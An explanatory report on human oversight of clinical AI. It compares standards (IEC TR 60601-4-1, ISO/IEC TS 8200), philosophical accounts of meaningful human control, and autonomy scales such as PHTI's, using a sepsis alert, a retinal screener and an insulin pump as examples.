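# Human control, autonomy levels and limits on manipulation in medical AI

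## What does it mean to keep a person in control of a clinical AI system?

A clinical AI system is software or equipment that uses artificial intelligence to inform, make or carry out decisions about a patient's care. The term covers both an alert in a hospital record that a doctor may ignore and a pump that doses a hormone all night while the patient sleeps. Legislators, standards bodies and hospitals nearly all want a person to stay in control of such systems, but they do not all mean the same thing by control. Some require only that a doctor may reject the output. Others want somebody who understands the output, has time to check it and will not suffer for disagreeing with it. Keeping a person in control is usually called human oversight, which means that named people understand a system, monitor it and can overrule or stop it.

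### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Engineers distinguish between automation and autonomy, which everyday speech tends to confuse. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, defines an automated system as one that functions without human intervention under specified conditions. An autonomous system can change its own goal or the domain it was intended for, without human intervention or oversight. By this definition, a pump that doses insulin all night is automated but not autonomous. It would become autonomous if it could start managing the wearer's blood pressure as well, without being told to.

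People in medicine usually treat autonomy as a scale. BSI, the British standards body, does the same in a draft vocabulary for aviation, where the scale describes how much human oversight and control a system has. BSI reserves "autonomous operation" for the end of the scale where no human is involved. A useful measure for clinical purposes is the degree of autonomy, meaning how much of a task the system does without a person. A clinical task includes monitoring the patient, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and a system can do all of one part and none of another.

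The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, outputs take effect without anyone approving or monitoring them. These terms describe only the person's place in the cycle, so a doctor who approves two hundred outputs an hour is in the loop, despite having an average of 18 seconds to review each one.

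Controllability is a property of a system that lets a controller observe the system's state, intervene and take over in time. In the draft of ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), a controller is an authorised human "or another external agent". A system can therefore be controllable even if other software controls it and no person does.

### A sepsis alert, a retinal screener and an insulin doser

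Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that can kill within hours or days. In April 2026 the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medicines and devices, cleared a sepsis alert from Bayesian Health. It was the first clearance for an AI system that monitors for sepsis continuously, according to MedCity News (2026), and many older sepsis tools have run in hospitals as general decision support without FDA review. The software uses 115 items from the patient's electronic record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications, and recalculates the risk within an hour of new data. When the risk is high, it flags the record "Sepsis Risk High" and summarizes the factors that may have contributed.

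The system only flags possible sepsis. A doctor decides whether the patient has it, staff give the antibiotics, and any of them can disregard the flag. Under the terms of the clearance, the flag must not be the sole basis for the doctor's judgement. The human is in the loop, so the system can help patients only through what staff do in response. Healthcare Dive cites a 2022 study that linked lower hospital mortality to alerts that a clinician confirmed within three hours, though this link does not by itself show that quick confirmation saved lives.

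Even so, the software has taken over part of the task. Bayesian's application to the FDA compares the alert with an older product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which makes a single prediction after a clinician has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. The new alert monitors adults in acute care whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Both products count as "adjunctive information", so the clinician has the same formal power over the decision even though the newer software monitors patients more autonomously.

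The retinal screener goes further, because no doctor reads the images before the software issues a result. Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices any loss of sight, and this type of device checks for that damage in an ordinary clinic. An assistant photographs the eyes, and the software grades the photographs and recommends either seeing an eye specialist or coming back for the next routine screening. People then act on that result, since the clinic makes any referral and the patient chooses whether to keep the appointment. If the device wrongly reports disease, the specialist will find the error at the visit, but if it misses disease, the patient goes home and may not be checked again for a year.

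An automated insulin doser does the whole task. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm works out the dose, and a pump delivers it. A clinician chooses the settings beforehand and sees the data afterwards. Between those points, the only overseer is the wearer, who can suspend delivery, switch to manual dosing or take the pump off. That puts the wearer on the loop, at least by day, but at night an alarm has to wake her before she can step in. For a small child, the overseer is a parent, who may be in another room.

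### What a right of veto leaves out

In each of these cases somebody has a formal power to say no, or at least to refuse to act on the result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes what else that person needs. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer needs four things to do this: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge to see what to do and when, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who can only watch lacks causal power, as does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that colleagues ignore by default. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, so a job dull enough to make any normal person's mind wander does not meet this requirement. The wearer of an insulin pump lacks both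 knowledge and self-control while asleep.

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), by two medical ethicists at the University of Tübingen, works out the conditions for doctors in particular, starting with why they should have any freedom to decide. Unlike a patient, who may refuse treatment for a bad reason or none, a doctor has no right to be arbitrary. She has discretion for the patient's good, because cases differ in ways that no general rule captures and somebody has to fit the treatment to the patient. The ethicists accept that discretion should therefore give way wherever something else serves the patient better. A doctor may not simply ignore a tool that demonstrably helps, though she may (and sometimes must) reject its advice when she has grounds to think it wrong for the case.

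This argument would favour removing the doctor's override if good trials showed that patients do better when nobody can overrule the system. Given the limits of the tools they knew in early 2024, the Tübingen pair think doctors still need discretion, and they name three conditions for exercising it.

One is information. Somebody reliable must have evaluated the tool, and the doctor must know enough about it to judge whether its advice suits her patient. She doesn't need to understand how the software reached its output, just as doctors have long prescribed treatments because trials show that they work, without fully knowing why. An explanation becomes valuable when it helps her notice that her patient belongs to a group for which the tool works badly. For example, Bayesian has not validated the sepsis alert for children, for maternity wards, for anyone within 90 minutes of surgery or for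 trauma patients whom staff have not yet stabilised. A doctor who does not know this will read too much into an alert, or the absence of one, on a maternity ward.

She also needs competence, which includes both clinical skill and the ability to weigh the system's output against her own judgement and any guideline that may conflict with it. She then has to explain the result to the patient well enough for the patient to consent. Disagreeing with the system is harder than agreeing, because someone who rejects a recommendation often has to bring more and better evidence than went into producing it. A doctor can therefore recognise an error and still decide that it isn't worth arguing about. This differs slightly from automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it, because she has recognised the error.

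The last condition is voluntariness. The Tübingen ethicists know of no proposal to oblige doctors to follow an AI system. But short staffing can leave doctors no time to review its recommendations, payment rules can reward accepting them, and fear of a lawsuit can turn them into what the ethicists call "quasi-commands".

Most of the documented failures of this kind come from outside medicine. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or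 banned overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. The EDPS gives a similar account of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its makers relied on oncologists to catch its mistakes, but many of those oncologists lacked the time or the understanding to challenge it.

The supervisor's staff conclude from such cases that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated by itself and build safeguards to match. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) adds that oversight should be proportionate to risk, so a low-risk tool may need only lighter checks.

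Taking away an overseer's choice may also change how she sees her own role. In a drone experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a flight without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings describe participants' perceptions, not how well they oversaw the flight, and may not hold on a hospital ward.

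### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Some philosophers think human control involves more than a well-informed, unhurried doctor who is free to veto the system. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) uses "meaningful human control" to mean control sufficient to preserve people's agency and responsibility. The idea comes from a theory of moral responsibility in which, roughly, a person controls her action if she would act differently given good reason to. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven extended this from one person's actions to a whole arrangement of software, staff, rules and institutions, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

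- Tracking: what the arrangement does must vary with the relevant reasons (intentions, values, norms) of the relevant people.
- Tracing: at least one person in it must understand what the technology can really do, and recognise her own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

The insulin doser shows how tracking differs from a veto. Suppose the wearer is about to go for a long run, which will lower her glucose. The sensor cannot detect her plan, but if the pump has an exercise setting, she can use it to adjust the dose for the run. If the pump has only an off switch, she can stop it, but the dose cannot reflect her reason for wanting less insulin.

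Pozzi and Santoni de Sio add that the relevant people include patients. Their case is NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction or misuse. Doctors see the score when deciding whether to prescribe. Its makers have not fully disclosed what goes into it. According to the legal scholarship that the two philosophers rely on, the inputs include a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and the distance a patient travelled to a doctor or pharmacy, the last of which penalises people in the countryside. One woman with endometriosis had to leave hospital after a high score, with no chance to explain herself. Her record was later found to include her pet's medication.

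On this argument, control requires that a decision take the relevant reasons into account. In treating pain, some of those reasons are facts that only the patient can supply. If clinicians give her account less credit than it deserves because a score contradicts it, the decision leaves those facts out, and control fails even though a human doctor made the decision. Philosophers call the wrong done to her epistemic injustice, an injustice to someone as a knower. The doctor's own reasons may also be left out, because a doctor who prescribes to a high-scoring patient risks legal liability and even her licence, so it is safer for her to follow the score. Patients who expect to be disbelieved may also stop volunteering information, and an override button will not help if the doctor never hears what would have led her to use it.

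This argument is persuasive about NarxCare but less so as a general account. The two philosophers chose a case in which testimony matters a lot, and they concede that it may matter less in radiology. It presumably matters little to the retinal screener too, since nothing the patient says alters the photograph. Their claim that patients silence themselves when faced with the score rests largely on plausibility and on research into other settings. The theory also gives no way to tell when a doctor's disbelief is undue. Tracking rules out undue disbelief but does not require a doctor to believe everyone, and opioid scores exist partly because some patients do mislead their doctors.

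### Which documents bind

The rules on all this come in documents of very different force. A law binds, and courts or regulators can punish a breach. A regulator's guidance explains how the regulator reads the law and expects to apply it, and a company may usually take another route if it can show that it meets the law itself. (The EDPS paper on oversight is weaker than that: its writers disclaim any legal interpretation.)

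A standard is a voluntary text that standards bodies have agreed on. It becomes a harmonised standard in the EU when a European body writes it at the European Commission's request and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, but can prove compliance another way. A technical specification is also voluntary. Standards bodies use it when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet agree on a full standard. ISO/IEC published the controllability draft as a technical specification, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). A technical report provides information but sets no requirements.

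A voluntary text can still become compulsory if a lawmaker includes it in a binding rule. In its clearance letter, the FDA reminds Bayesian that it must comply with the US quality regulation for medical devices, which now incorporates clauses of ISO 13485, an international standard on how device makers manage quality.

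## How do technical standards specify a device's autonomy and the means of taking control back?

Two voluntary documents address most of this question. *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), a technical report numbered IEC TR 60601-4-1, helps manufacturers work out how much of a task a device does without a person. It belongs to the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) 60601 series, which contains the main safety standards for medical electrical equipment. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on controllability, describes what a person or another system needs in order to take over. An automated insulin doser shows why a manufacturer needs both. The device does nearly everything by itself at night. A manufacturer can use the IEC report to describe that autonomy, but the description doesn't establish whether the wearer could step in before she came to harm.

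### Four functions

The IEC report grew out of work on robots. In 2006 an ISO group began work on a safety standard for personal care robots, and it soon saw that medical robots would probably need to be handled separately. A joint ISO and IEC working group first met in 2011. Its members thought that degree of autonomy might distinguish a medical robot from other equipment, but then noticed that plenty of existing equipment had some autonomy too. Their report therefore covers any medical electrical equipment with a degree of autonomy, whether or not it is a robot.

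ISO's robot vocabulary used the phrase "a degree of autonomy" without defining it, according to Kiyoyuki Chinzei, who led the project to write the first international safety standard for surgical robots (*Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, 2019). *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* quotes the IEC report's definition, a "taxonomy based on the properties and capabilities" of the equipment that relate to autonomy. This is an odd definition, since a taxonomy sorts things and a degree is a position on a scale. It makes more sense alongside the four functions into which the report divides a task: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. Monitoring covers both the patient's condition and how the current action is going. Each function can be done by a person, the device or both together.

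The working group also recommends that manufacturers avoid "automatic" when describing a degree of autonomy, because some existing standards use the word for functions with various degrees of it. It reserves "autonomous" for equipment with full autonomy and asks people to use the word carefully. An insulin doser that performed all four functions without help could therefore be autonomous by the working group's definition, but automated in the ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI.

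The four functions come from research by two engineers, Mica Endsley and David Kaber, on people who supervise automated systems. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* presents a taxonomy of the ways a person and a computer can share control of these functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting the best one and implementing it. Designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine. Intermediate levels were attractive because they might keep the operator involved, so that she would know what the system was doing and cope better when she had to intervene.

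Intermediate levels of automation were meant to solve the problem of "out-of-the-loop" performance. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley apply this label broadly, to an operator who watches for a critical event, one who decides whether to intervene, and even one who accepts or rejects what a computer proposes. A doctor who approves each output is "in the loop" in the sense used in most AI policy, but she may still have the weaknesses of someone outside it, because she only reacts to work the computer has already done.

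Jamieson and Skraaning, who study people running complex industrial processes, report that models based on such levels have been of little use for predicting performance there. Their paper is a reply to Kaber, and they agree with his suggestion that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four functions are therefore a good way to record who does what, but they are much less reliable for predicting whether the person left with the monitoring will do it well.

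### Classifying the insulin doser

An annex to the IEC report gives three methods for using the four functions to classify a device's autonomy. The descriptive method matches the device to a category described in words. The binary method assigns each function to either the person or the device. The weighted method assesses each function in more detail.

Before using any of them, the manufacturer has to decide what the task is. The table below applies the four functions to two tasks of a hypothetical insulin pump, which corrects glucose by itself at night but prompts the wearer to enter her meals and confirm the dose.

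| Function | Correcting glucose overnight | Dosing for a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Device measures glucose | Device measures glucose; wearer reports the meal |
| Generate | Device calculates possible doses | Device calculates a dose |
| Select | Device | Wearer confirms or changes the dose |
| Execute | Device delivers the insulin | Device delivers the insulin |

The pump performs all four functions overnight, but at dinner it performs only two of them fully and shares a third. It therefore has no single degree of autonomy unless its manufacturer chooses one of these tasks to represent the whole product. The degree would change again if the task were managing a patient's diabetes over three months, because the clinician's part would then count too.

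The methods can also give different results for the same job. Both the device and the wearer supply information needed to monitor a meal, but a strictly binary method must assign the monitoring to one or the other, while a weighted method can record that they share it. As Chinzei points out, the IEC report provides no way to convert one method's results into another's. Two manufacturers could therefore classify nearly identical pumps differently, and a hospital would learn very little from comparing the results.

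*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), which deals with robots that work alongside clinicians, recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow can run without input, and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. The last item matters most for the insulin pump, because the IEC functions show that the pump selects the overnight dose but not who would be accountable for a bad one.

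### From classification to design

A manufacturer classifies a device to design it better. It first defines the intended use, meaning the purpose, users, patients and setting for which it sells the device. It then identifies what could go wrong and decides how to control those risks, following ISO 14971, the general risk management standard for medical devices. Under that standard, safer design comes first, protective measures such as alarms come second, and warnings and instructions come last, so relying on an overseer who has read the manual is one of the weaker safeguards, though often the cheapest.

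Chinzei considers it one of the IEC report's most important messages that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk, and that a low degree of autonomy does not guarantee low risk. One of the report's worked examples is an automated external defibrillator, which analyses the heart's rhythm and works out whether a shock is needed, so that a bystander can use it. A less autonomous machine would leave that judgement to the bystander, who probably cannot read a heart trace.

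Autonomy can still make a device more dangerous in ways its designers did not intend. Chinzei reads the report as saying that autonomy creates no new kind of hazard, but does create new ways for existing hazards to occur. Insulin overdose, for example, was a danger before pumps were automated, but with automation a faulty sensor can lead to an overdose while the wearer believes the system is keeping her safe. The working group itself warns that airlines have often adopted more autonomy to reduce risk, yet it has also been a major contributor to fatal accidents.

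One reason is the loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the system is doing and where it is heading. The report's guidance on usability engineering, which means designing a device around the people who will use it, covers this along with the operator's reaction time, what she can sense and respond to, and whether she can detect a malfunction. A pump designer could work through these by asking:

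- Can the wearer tell at a glance whether the pump is in automated mode?
- How long does she take to respond to the alarm, and can she hear it through a duvet?
- Would she notice if the sensor were reading 20% too high?

The last of these is the hardest, because she knows her glucose mainly from the sensor. A second measurement, such as a finger-prick test, would let her check the sensor's reading.

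The report then discusses two terms from the parent standard, IEC 60601-1. Basic safety concerns physical dangers such as electric shock, fire or crushing. Essential performance is whatever the device must keep doing, within stated limits, to avoid unacceptable risk. For an ordinary insulin pump, this might mean delivering the dose the user entered. If the device also chooses the dose, its manufacturer has to consider whether accurate sensing and sound calculation are also part of its essential performance. A separate sensor or a phone may do part of that work, and the report has an annex on essential performance distributed in this way.

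Another of its examples is a lower-extremity exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs. The working group compared the person's physical and cognitive capability with the clinical function needed, then split that function into smaller tasks. This is a sensible start, because what the device should do depends on what the wearer can't do. Someone with a spinal injury and a clear mind might let the frame control the stepping but decide for herself when to stand up. Someone with impaired attention after a stroke might need the frame not to start until she is balanced. The two frames could therefore need quite different degrees of autonomy, even if they had the same motors.

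### What a controller needs

ISO/IEC TS 8200 addresses how the wearer gets control back, which none of the above specifies. It sets two conditions for controllability. The system must represent its state to a controller well enough to be controlled, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which moves it from one state to another.

A state is a stage of the system's operation, such as automated dosing, manual dosing or suspended delivery. The specification recommends that every state be meaningful for the system's purpose, observable by qualified people, long enough to test and reachable by a defined set of operations. A pump, for example, should not have a mode that its screen cannot show or that the wearer can reach only by removing the battery.

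The controller works through control points, the parts of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. On the pump, these might include a suspend button, a menu for manual dosing and a command from a phone. ISO/IEC distinguishes transferring control from applying a control. In a transfer, one controller releases the control points and another takes them over. Applying a control, such as pressing suspend, comes afterwards. A wearer can therefore complete the transfer, leaving the pump in manual mode, without yet having done anything about her falling glucose.

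Transferring control also has a cost. ISO/IEC define the cost of control as the resources it uses, including time and energy, plus its effects on everything else. For the insulin doser, that includes lost sleep for the wearer and perhaps her partner. The pump may also be unable to detect whether anyone has noticed the alarm, and the wearer may not know whether the pump has stopped dosing or is waiting for her to confirm. A clear message and a required acknowledgement would remove much of this uncertainty, though the acknowledgement takes time too.

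A manufacturer then has to test whether all this works. The specification covers functional tests, non-functional tests and validation, which includes reviewing how the system has performed. In engineering generally, a functional test would check that the suspend command stops the pump, while a non-functional test might measure how quickly it does so or whether it still works on a low battery. Validation checks whether the product meets the need it was built for. A pump that stops within a second of the command on every bench test could still fail validation if half of its wearers slept through the alarm.

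ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it. The controller need not be human. It could be a separate safety program that stops insulin delivery when glucose falls too fast. ISO/IEC call controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight, but it does not guarantee that anyone is overseeing the device.

### Direct, supervisory and no control

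In a chapter on artificial intelligence in medical devices, Koen Cobbaert (2021) sorts devices by whether the user has direct control, supervisory control or no control while the device operates. Direct control corresponds roughly to a human in the loop, and supervisory control to a human on the loop. With no control, the AI acts by itself and the user cannot intervene in time, even if she is watching.

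He calls devices under direct or supervisory control "heteronomous" and devices that provide no means of timely intervention "autonomous". A hybrid device mixes these arrangements across its functions. This is another meaning of "autonomous", and probably the most useful one for an overseer, because it depends on whether she has time to intervene.

Cobbaert does not think that a person should always have control. His example is an eye-surgery robot that uses machine learning. The surgeon may be too slow and know too little about the machine's state to help in the moment, so taking her out of the loop could be safer, provided that people continuously oversee the robot's performance and review results for individual patients and for groups. This supervision can reveal a pattern of poor results and lead someone to change or withdraw the robot, but it comes too late for a patient whose operation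 has already gone wrong.

He also describes how a person can formally have control but lose it in practice. A partly self-driving car might go 100,000 km without an accident, and the driver may come to trust it so much that she no longer watches closely enough to take over. The same could happen with a pump that has worked correctly for two years. Whether its wearer has supervisory control or none depends partly on how closely she usually watches it.

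### Is there enough time?

Cobbaert's "timely" and ISO/IEC's "reasonable time" both leave the number open. One way to fill it in is to add up the steps between the start of a problem and the person's response, then compare the total with the time until harm:

detection + alarm + orientation + action < time to harm

Detection is the time the device takes to register the problem. The alarm step lasts until the person notices the signal. Orientation is the time she needs to understand what is wrong, and action is the time she takes to do something about it.

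The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the pump has given too much insulin, and the wearer's glucose is falling by 1 milligram per decilitre (mg/dL) every minute. If the alarm sounds at 70 mg/dL and harm begins at 54, there are 16 minutes between the alarm and the start of harm.

| Step | Wearer awake (minutes) | Wearer asleep (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: wait for the next sensor reading | 5 | 5 |
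| Alarm: until she notices it | 1 | 12 |
| Orientation: read the screen, work out the problem | 1 | 3 |
| Action: suspend the pump, swallow some sugar | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 23 |
| Time to harm | 16 | 16 |

The pump's user has seven minutes to spare if she is awake at dinner, but she is seven minutes late if she is asleep at night. On these numbers, the pump gives her supervisory control at dinner and no control at night, even though its suspend button works both times.

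This sum is too low, though, because it stops when she acts. Sugar takes time to reach the blood, and insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops. If the sugar needs ten minutes to halt the fall, the totals rise to 19 and 33 minutes, and she is late even when awake. For any treatment with a delayed effect, the calculation needs a fifth term for the time the action takes to work.

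Of the changes a designer could make, an earlier alarm would help most. If it sounded at 90 mg/dL instead of 70, the wearer would have 36 minutes, enough to succeed both awake and asleep, though with only three minutes to spare at night. However, the alarm would also sound more often on nights when her glucose would have levelled off by itself. She may start to sleep through the alarms or switch them off, and then the 12 minutes in the table would be far too low.

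That three-minute margin is also easily lost. If she took 20 minutes to wake instead of 12, the total would be 41 minutes and she would be late again. If her glucose fell twice as fast, she would have only 18 minutes from the earlier alarm, so even the 19-minute waking response would be a minute too slow. A manufacturer therefore has to test slow responses and fast falls in glucose, because an average would hide both. It also has to decide how rare a failure must be for the risk to be acceptable, which a timing formula cannot determine.

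### When nobody responds

If the wearer cannot respond in time, the device needs a safe action it can take without her. A physiologic closed-loop system, which adjusts treatment using measurements from the patient's body, can do part of this. The pump could suspend delivery as soon as its software predicts low blood glucose. In the example above, this would eliminate the 18 minutes the sleeping wearer needs to notice, understand and act. Suspension cannot remove the insulin she has already received, so it has to start early to do much good.

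An insulin pump also cannot safely suspend dosing all night. ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A pump that has stopped dosing may meet this definition for half an hour. But a person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours, so the same state becomes unsafe if it continues. The designer has to limit how long the suspension lasts and decide what happens next.

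Stopping is a better default for some other devices. When a surgeon operates a surgical robot by hand controls, the operators are responsible for monitoring its movement continuously, and the robot must stop quickly when one of them commands it. Chinzei, writing before the final text of the surgical robot standard was published, describes a change to this arrangement. The parent standard accepted continuous monitoring by the operator as protection against trapping someone in the machinery, but a surgeon who is watching the view from inside the patient's body cannot also watch the robot's arms outside it. The new standard would therefore let an assistant surgeon or a nurse watch the arms.

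Lost connections need a fallback too. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump can still carry out commands, but neither it nor the wearer has a current glucose reading. The pump might then return to a fixed background dose that her clinician set in advance. This is open-loop dosing, because the pump no longer adjusts the dose to a measurement. The situation is worse if the pump stops receiving commands from the phone and has no button of its own. ISO/IEC call this an out-of-control state, in which the system cannot listen for or carry out feasible instructions. A physical button on the pump would give the wearer a control point that does not depend on the phone.

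For requirements specific to such devices, a manufacturer would turn to IEC 60601-1-10, which covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, and in the United States also to the FDA's guidance on them. An annex to the 2017 IEC report gives examples of how closed-loop systems can take on each of the four functions. A fallback changes that classification, because when the pump returns to a fixed dose, it still executes but no longer selects the dose itself.

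### Limits and revisions

Neither the IEC report nor the surgical robot standard sets a maximum degree of autonomy. The IEC report does not assign risk levels to degrees of autonomy, so a manufacturer cannot tell from a device's classification whether it is safe enough. IEC describes the report as informative and says it should not be used as the basis for a test procedure. The working group thought highly autonomous equipment was too new and changing too fast for general standardisation. Similarly, the surgical robot standard leaves out requirements specific to robots with some autonomy because its developers wanted more experience first.

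TS 8200 has a different weakness. ISO/IEC wrote it for every kind of organisation that develops or uses AI, so it cannot set a maximum handover time for a pump, a ventilator or a surgical robot. Manufacturers have to work out that limit from the patient's physiology and the likely behaviour of whoever is on duty. The specification does provide terms they can use for this, and a reason to test the handover as well as the algorithm.

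The working group wrote the IEC report for electrical equipment, so it also leaves out software with no medical hardware of its own, such as a sepsis alert that runs inside a hospital's record system. IEC is preparing a replacement that would cover such an alert. According to the project's ISO catalogue page, *Medical electrical equipment*, the new document will extend to medical device software, including software outside the 60601 series, and will change "degree of autonomy" to "level of autonomy".

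The replacement is at an early stage. The project entered the work programme on 1 April 2026, according to ISS's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, and the working group has prepared a draft. According to the proposal on BSI's consultation site, the project was started partly for administrative reasons, as IEC now needs to turn technical reports of this kind into technical specifications. The proposal also describes level of autonomy as an important concept for all the committees that write IEC's medical equipment standards. The published scope still describes guidance and mentions no upper limit on autonomy.

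Until the replacement arrives, the 2017 text remains in use, and IEC's catalogue lists it as stable until 2028. Russia has based a national standard on it, also in the form of guidance, which has been in force since January 2024 according to Gostinfo's *GOST R 60.2.2.2-2023* (2023). The parent standard, IEC 60601-1, is also undergoing a major revision that will lead to a fourth edition, according to *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards*, an article in the trade magazine In Compliance. European bodies are separately writing standards to support the EU's AI Act.

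The four functions themselves should carry over easily to software. A sepsis alert monitors the patient and generates one possible explanation for the doctor to consider, while people select and carry out the treatment. The retinal screener also selects between a referral and routine follow-up, and leaves only the execution to the clinic and the patient.

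## How do other scales grade the autonomy of clinical AI, and do they agree?

The IEC report gives a manufacturer a profile of four functions, which is informative but awkward to base a rule on. A single level is easier to use because a hospital can require a trial before using any system above Level 2, and an insurer can pay a different fee for such systems. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed levels for medicine in general in *Defining autonomy in medical AI* (2020). They thought that assessing a system's risk depends critically on how far its makers intend it to act by itself, and they hoped that levels would help with regulation and clinical evaluation.

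### Four levels of prescribing

In February 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) published a narrower scale, for software that helps to prescribe blood pressure drugs, in its report on a November 2025 workshop in Washington. The participants came from health systems, insurers, technology developers, universities, investment firms and federal agencies, so some of them stand to gain if autonomous systems spread.

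| Level | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Displays blood pressure trends | Reviews the data and decides on any change |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Recommends a change of medication, or escalates out-of-range readings | Must approve |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | Tells the patient to change the dose, using an approved algorithm | Steps in only if a safety threshold is crossed |
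| 4. Full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions by itself | Nothing |

The steps between levels are uneven because the criterion changes from one step to the next. Level 2 differs from Level 1 in what the software produces, since it interprets the readings as well as displaying them. Level 3 differs from Level 2 in what the clinician does, because she no longer approves each change. Level 4 differs from Level 3 in two ways, because the clinician's oversight ends and the software may start a drug as well as adjust a dose.

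Some systems therefore don't clearly fit any level. PHTI calls Level 4 hypothetical, saying that no FDA-cleared product works without oversight. Yet the same report describes a pilot in Utah in which software renews routine prescriptions without human involvement. That software has less oversight than Level 3 requires, but its job is much narrower than Level 4 describes, because a renewal doesn't start a drug or change a dose.

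According to PHTI, most products on the market are at Level 1 or 2, and many health systems are uneasy about going further. PHTI thinks evidence is building for Levels 3 and 4, but the randomised trials it cites tested lower levels. Two of them, from 2008 and 2024, gave doctors computerised decision support. These trials measured the doctor and the software together, so they can't show how patients would do if the doctor stopped checking the software. For Level 3, PHTI refers to pilots of autonomous coaching that lowered blood pressure. The trial it cites offered patients lifestyle guidance and had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence about software that changes drug doses.

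### Three devices on three scales

The table below classifies the sepsis alert, the retinal screener and the insulin doser on the PHTI scale and under two schemes from the previous section, the IEC's four functions and Cobbaert's classes of user control. PHTI wrote its levels for prescribing, so its column works only if "a change of medication" is read to mean any clinical decision, and even then each entry is only the nearest fit.

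| Device | Functions the device performs (IEC) | User's control (Cobbaert) | Nearest PHTI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Monitors, generates | Direct | 2 |
| Retinal screener | Monitors, generates, selects | Direct | 3 for a referral, 4 for an all-clear |
| Insulin doser, overnight | All four | Supervisory if the wearer can wake in time, otherwise none | 3 if the wearer counts as an overseer, otherwise 4 |

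The schemes roughly agree about the sepsis alert. It fits PHTI's Level 2 in that it analyses the record and escalates, but it recommends no treatment for the clinician to approve. PHTI's levels also don't show how much of the monitoring a system does, which the IEC functions can record. The older Sepsis ImmunoScore would probably be at Level 2 as well, although it does far less of the monitoring than the alert.

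The scales disagree most about the retinal screener. By Cobbaert's criterion it is as heteronomous as the sepsis alert, because the software does nothing to the patient and people have plenty of time before they act on its result. By PHTI's criterion it is much more autonomous, because no clinician approves the grade. Both classifications are accurate, but the clinic's control offers little protection when the software misses disease, because the assistant has time to object but no reason to. A specialist will check a referral but not an all-clear, so the device has a different level of autonomy for each result.

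The disagreement over the insulin doser is about who counts as the overseer. At PHTI's Level 3, a clinician steps in when a reading crosses a threshold. The pump's alarm alerts the wearer, and her clinician may not see the data for weeks. The pump is at Level 3 if the wearer counts as the overseer, but closer to Level 4 if only a clinician does, except that it never starts a prescription. Cobbaert counts any user who can act in time as an overseer.

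The devices' ranking also depends on the scale. The doser is the most autonomous device on the IEC functions, and on Cobbaert's classes if the wearer sleeps through the alarm. On PHTI's scale, the screener's all-clear is arguably at least as autonomous as the doser. All three schemes agree only that the sepsis alert is no more autonomous than either of the other devices.

### Four things in one number

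Critics of autonomy levels can attribute these disagreements to a basic fault. A single number combines what the system can do, what people permit it to do, how bad an error would be, and whether anyone could intervene in time, even though these vary separately.

*Beyond the Exam*, an essay published by Becker's Hospital Review, separates a system's ability from its permission to act. Developers usually test clinical AI much as medical schools test students, with structured questions and simulated patients. Such tests can show that a system performs like a doctor, but the essay argues that they can't show that it should be allowed to act as one, or who would answer for the harm if it did. The essay proposes "ethical redlines", which are decisions that stay with people however capable the software becomes. This is an argument from medical ethics, not a finding, but the distinction between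 ability and permission holds even if one rejects the redlines. Two hospitals could buy the same blood pressure software, and one could require a doctor's approval for every change while the other let the software instruct patients directly. The same software would then be at Level 2 in the first hospital and Level 3 in the second.

The level doesn't measure how much harm an error could cause. Software that adjusts a common blood pressure tablet and software that adjusts warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding, could both be at Level 3. The stakes also depend on the patients. PHTI's participants disagreed about whether to try autonomous systems first on lower-risk patients, who have less to lose from an error, or on high-need patients, who have more to gain. The level would be the same for either group, so it couldn't help them decide.

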